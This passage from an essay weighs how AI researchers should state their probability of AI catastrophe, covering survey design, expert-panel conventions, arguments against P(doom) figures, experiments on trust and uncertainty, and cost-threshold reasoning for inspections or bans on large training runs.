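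AI Impacts could add a second round to its survey fairly cheaply. After a researcher gave her probability of extinction, the survey could show her how people answered last time and ask again. Her answer might change from 50% to 30%. The survey should show her the numbers without the arguments, so that any change would be deference. The first question would have to ask for her own impression, which she may struggle to separate from what she knows of her colleagues' opinions.

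The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rates the likelihood of an outcome on one scale and its authors' confidence in the finding on another. "Very likely" means at least 90%, and "unlikely" means at most 33%. Confidence runs from very low to very high, and depends on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Disagreement therefore lowers the confidence rating, but the probability doesn't have to move towards anyone else's estimate. A panel on AI might write "15%, very low confidence: limited evidence, low agreement".

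That is more informative than 15% alone. But if the panel used the official word for 15%, it would tell the public that a catastrophe is "unlikely", which sounds like advice not to worry. The climate panel also usually gives a likelihood only for findings in which it has high confidence, so a panel that copied it strictly might publish no probability.

American National Intelligence Estimates combine the views of several agencies, and an agency that disagrees can explain its dissent in the text. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq judged that Baghdad was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it didn't find the evidence compelling. A public version released that month attributed the main view to "most analysts" but didn't name the bureau or give its reasons.

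For AI, a panel might agree on 10% and publish with it a note from one member explaining why her own reasoning leads her to 50%. She could then support 10% as the figure for governments to use and still have her reasoning on record. The panel would have to agree on a figure first, which would be hard when its members' estimates differ a thousandfold.

### What a range means

Some researchers answer with a range. Jan Leike, who co-leads alignment research at Anthropic, said in 2023 that he would probably give 10 to 90%. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. These answers honestly convey that the speakers hadn't settled on a figure, but a listener can't tell whether a range covers the values a speaker might reach after more thought or the answers her colleagues give. If a researcher merges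 her inside-view and all-things-considered estimates into "15 to 50%", listeners can't tell which number is which, or which one she would act on.

People who have to act need one figure anyway. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a nine-in-ten chance that AI is the kind of technology that carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a one-in-ten chance that it is the kind that carries a 60% risk. Her credence in catastrophe is

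0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%,

although she thinks the true risk is probably 1%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that averages are misleading when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and prefers to show the whole distribution. Bates's own distribution makes it more likely than not that the risk is below 3%. The same is true of this researcher, and a government that heard only that would prepare for a much smaller danger than she expects. Showing the distribution helps people see how she reasons, as long as she gives the average too.

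### The case against giving any number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore all these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic in three ways. She can use a reference class, as car insurers do, but extinction by AI has none. She can reason from a trusted model, as astronomers do when they use physics and thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how rare large ones are, but nobody has such a model for AI. Or she can offer a personal judgement and ask people to trust it because of her record. These judgements varied widely even among the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, where a quarter put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

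They don't think a good record helps. Their calculation compares a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with a rival who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The first is the better forecaster, but being 95% sure of seeing this in their scores would take about 100 million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under squared error. A record therefore can't show whether someone who says 1% should have said one in a million.

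This is a strong objection to trusting small probabilities, but a much weaker one to choosing between 15% and 50%. If two people forecast a series of events that happen 15% of the time, one saying 15% and the other 50%, about twenty events would usually be enough to show who was better. But there won't be twenty comparable AI catastrophes to check.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most estimates are too high. People often go into AI because they believe it will change the world, and some in the safety community state a high P(doom) to show commitment. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. A logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty for saying 0% about something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to lean high. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think people who want governments to restrict others' freedom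 carry the burden of proof.

A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify restricting AI, then Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restrictions would probably increase it. They would recommend policies that do some good whether the risk is large or negligible, but the same reader pointed out that those policies should also be good enough if the risk is high. Forecasters have also replied that people who state probabilities about AI progress can be held to account when the results come in.

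Narayanan and Kapoor don't ask forecasters to keep quiet, but they want anyone who publishes a forecast to explain the process and evidence behind it. They would have officials ignore surveys that report only an average. A researcher who gives both numbers and says whose opinions account for the difference has partly explained her forecast.

Cosmos Institute makes a related objection about calibration. A superforecaster's 17% is useful because she has said 17% about many other things and roughly 17% of them happened. Nobody can check a P(doom) of 30% this way, since the speaker can claim to have allowed for either outcome. The essay adds that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one, by spreading money over several approaches, starting with steps that are easy to reverse, and waiting for observable results before spending more.

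Pandemics are a poor comparison because there have been several in the past century or so, so we know roughly how often they come. Officials also need some idea of how likely each danger is to decide how much to spend on the first cheap step and which danger to spend it on. But the advice about reversible steps is good for anyone who distrusts the numbers, and it makes the exact number matter less.

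Yudkowsky, despite his reputation for near-certainty, also dislikes the question "What's your P(doom)?" In 2008 he advised people not to turn a non-numerical hunch into a numerical probability. More recently he suggested asking instead for the minimum policy that would prevent extinction. People who answer that have to say how they think the danger works. They still need probabilities, though, because no policy removes the risk completely, and people may disagree about whether a policy that leaves a 10% risk is enough.

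In a note under the list of scientists' estimates on If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares also call it defeatist to give one probability instead of several, each assuming a different response from society. Suppose one researcher thinks the risk is 80% if governments do nothing and 10% if they cooperate, and considers the two equally likely. Another thinks the risk is 45% whatever governments do. Both will say 45%, but the first believes cooperation would cut the risk by 70 percentage points and the second believes it would make no difference. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that if listeners assume everyone thinks like the second researcher, they will give up, and a preventable disaster will happen because people expected it.

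A single figure does leave out what an official most needs to know, but a researcher can fix this by giving more numbers. She can say "80% if nobody acts, 10% if governments cooperate", and give each estimate as an impression, an all-things-considered credence, or both. Four figures are too many for a radio interview, but they would fit easily into a written answer to a parliamentary committee.

### What happens when people refuse

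If a researcher gives no number, listeners will read a probability into whatever she says instead. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, though they had all agreed on the phrase. "I'm seriously worried about AI" is at least as vague. If a researcher whose estimate is 15% and another whose estimate is 50% both say it, listeners will think they agree.

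People misread numbers too. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They thought an optimist's figure should be about a thousand times smaller. After Hubinger's post in September 2026, Axios noted that inside an AI company, 10% can mean that nobody knows what an unprecedented technology will do, whereas most people compare it with a 10% chance that their plane will crash. But in both cases everyone knew which figure they were arguing about and could ask what the speaker meant. Kent's colleagues, by contrast, didn't find out that they disagreed until he asked for numbers.

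Even rough figures help people see where they disagree. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends asking people who work at AI companies for theirs, because someone below 1% probably needs to hear the arguments, while someone at 80% needs to talk about what to do. Shapira, the podcast host whose list of claims Robins used, defends the question for the same reason, and says that guests' policy positions often follow from their answers. This is a good argument for giving a number, but it doesn't help a researcher choose between 15% and 50%, since either would show that she takes the danger seriously.

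Researchers who refuse to give a number also change the averages that other people quote. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among about 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the doomers' perspective. If sceptics refuse more often than worried people, the average of the remaining answers will be too high. Suppose five researchers think the risk is 1% and five think it is 9%, which averages 5%. If three of the sceptics refuse, the average rises to 6.7%. Someone in Dietterich's position could give a low figure and add a complaint about the wording, so that the average would still include his estimate.

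### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Some people keep their doubts, or their higher number, to themselves because they expect to lose the audience's trust. Experiments have tested whether expressing doubt lowers trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments in which 4,249 people read short texts containing a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK (1,484,000). Some saw only that figure, while others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who produced it.

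Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, did much the same with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid pandemic. Their statistic was that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, with a range of 10 to 34%. The table shows the change in trust, in standard deviations, compared with people who saw only the 17% figure.

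| Experiment | What people also saw | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments pooled | A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments pooled | "Could be somewhat higher or lower" | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | A numerical range | −0.11 | No clear change |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | "Could be somewhat higher or lower" | −0.19 | −0.09 |

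A fall of 0.15 is small. The typical person who saw the range trusted the number about as much as someone at the 44th percentile of those who didn't. The typical person who saw the vague sentence was at about the 29th percentile. Van der Bles and colleagues also tested ranges on the live BBC News website, where they surveyed 1,531 readers of an article on unemployment. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as those who saw only 3.9%.

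Part of a second study by Kerr and colleagues, with 2,309 people in the UK, concerned the future, as AI risk does. Some participants read a forecast of 591 Covid deaths a day for the coming week, with or without a range of 371 to 1,081, and the range did not detectably reduce trust. Kerr and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people who saw a range for future Covid deaths said they trusted scientists less. On balance, though, someone who puts figures on her doubt seems to lose little trust, and less than someone who says vaguely that she might be wrong.

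The researcher's two numbers differ by a factor of three because other experts disagree with her, so stating both admits more than a margin of error. The evidence on disagreement is less reassuring. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes a study in which people trusted experts less when half of them affirmed a link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease and half denied it than when all of them agreed that the link was uncertain. It also describes readers who trusted scientists more when the scientists themselves disclosed the uncertainty in their work. A researcher who tells an interviewer both her numbers is probably more like the scientists who disclosed their own uncertainty, though none of these experiments tested a speaker with two probabilities.

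Who the researcher is may affect trust more than how she phrases her estimate. A 2025 experiment, *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, asked people about a scientist who disagreed with another scientist's claim. They trusted him 0.40 standard deviations less if he had a conflict of interest, and 0.93 less if his expertise was in an unrelated field. By that measure, an AI company employee loses more trust by owning shares than by giving a range. AI researchers may also start with less trust than statisticians. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than scientists in general in both 2024 and 2025.

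The experiments on AI risk messages don't settle whether a lower number works better. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children mobilised them most. This gives campaigners a reason to talk about something other than extinction, but no reason to state a 15% chance of extinction rather than a 50% one, because both are messages about extinction.

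*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people saw headlines about AI. Respondents worried much more about immediate harms than existential ones, and headlines about catastrophe didn't distract them from the immediate harms. That removes one reason for researchers to play down existential risk.

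*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people at Harvard in March 2026, taken before and after a talk and two-sided conversation about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the risk, if AI development went on unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. So a blunt message didn't put these newcomers off. But they had chosen to attend, half the audience already thought the risk was 50% or more, and no comparison group heard a milder talk.

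The case for softening therefore rests mostly on people's impressions of what audiences will accept. An experiment could test those impressions by giving different groups the same interview with 15%, with 50%, or with both figures and an explanation, and asking whether they trusted the speaker and what they wanted done about the risk.

### When the choice of number changes a decision

A researcher may be agonising over two numbers that would lead a government to do the same thing. Meteorologists use a simple rule to work out when a forecast matters. If a farmer can spend £100 on covers to save a crop worth £1,000 from frost, he should buy them when the chance of frost is above 10%. In general, someone who wants the best result on average should act if

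probability > cost of acting ÷ loss that acting would avoid.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost £100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. Independent inspections of AI companies might cost £0.2 trillion and remove a twentieth of the risk, whatever its size. They would be worth £5 trillion if a catastrophe were certain, so the threshold above which they are worth their cost is a risk of 0.2 ÷ 5, or 4%. A long ban on the largest training runs might cost £15 trillion in lost growth and remove half the risk. It would be worth £50 trillion if a catastrophe were certain, so its threshold is 30%. These costs and effects are invented, but the same arithmetic works with better estimates.

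| Probability of catastrophe | Average saving from inspections (cost £0.2 trillion) | Average saving from a ban (cost £15 trillion) | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £0.25 trillion | £2.5 trillion | Inspect |
| 15% | £0.75 trillion | £7.5 trillion | Inspect |
| 50% | £2.5 trillion | £25 trillion | Inspect, and consider a ban |

A government should make the same decision about inspections at 15% as at 50%, and even at the 5% median from the AI Impacts survey. It should impose the ban at 50% but not at 15%. The two numbers lead to different decisions only when the threshold falls between them, and where the threshold falls depends on guesses about costs and benefits that are at least as uncertain as the probability. If the ban removed only a fifth of the risk, its threshold would be 75%, and neither number would justify it.

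The size of the loss matters just as much. A year's output is a low estimate of the loss from human extinction. If the loss were ten times as large, the threshold for inspections would fall to 0.4% and the threshold for the original ban to 3%, so a government that puts the risk at 15% should choose both. Narayanan and Kapoor object that some people value all future lives so highly that any probability above zero would justify any policy, and they compare this to Pascal's wager. For someone who reasons like that, it makes no difference whether the probability is 15% or 50%. Most governments don't reason that way, and they would probably try the cheap and reversible measures first.

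The rule assumes that the probability is the risk if nobody acts. Most statements of P(doom) already allow for some action, so an official who puts them into the formula will get the wrong answer. The researcher who thinks the risk is 80% without cooperation and 10% with it, and gives cooperation an even chance, would say 45%, but the official should use the 70-point difference to decide whether cooperation is worth its cost.

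If a researcher believes the risk is 50% but tells an official 15% to keep his trust, his decision about inspections stays the same. On these figures, though, she talks him out of a ban she thinks is worthwhile. If her credence is 15% and she gives her impression of 50% without saying it is only her impression, he may impose a ban she would vote against.
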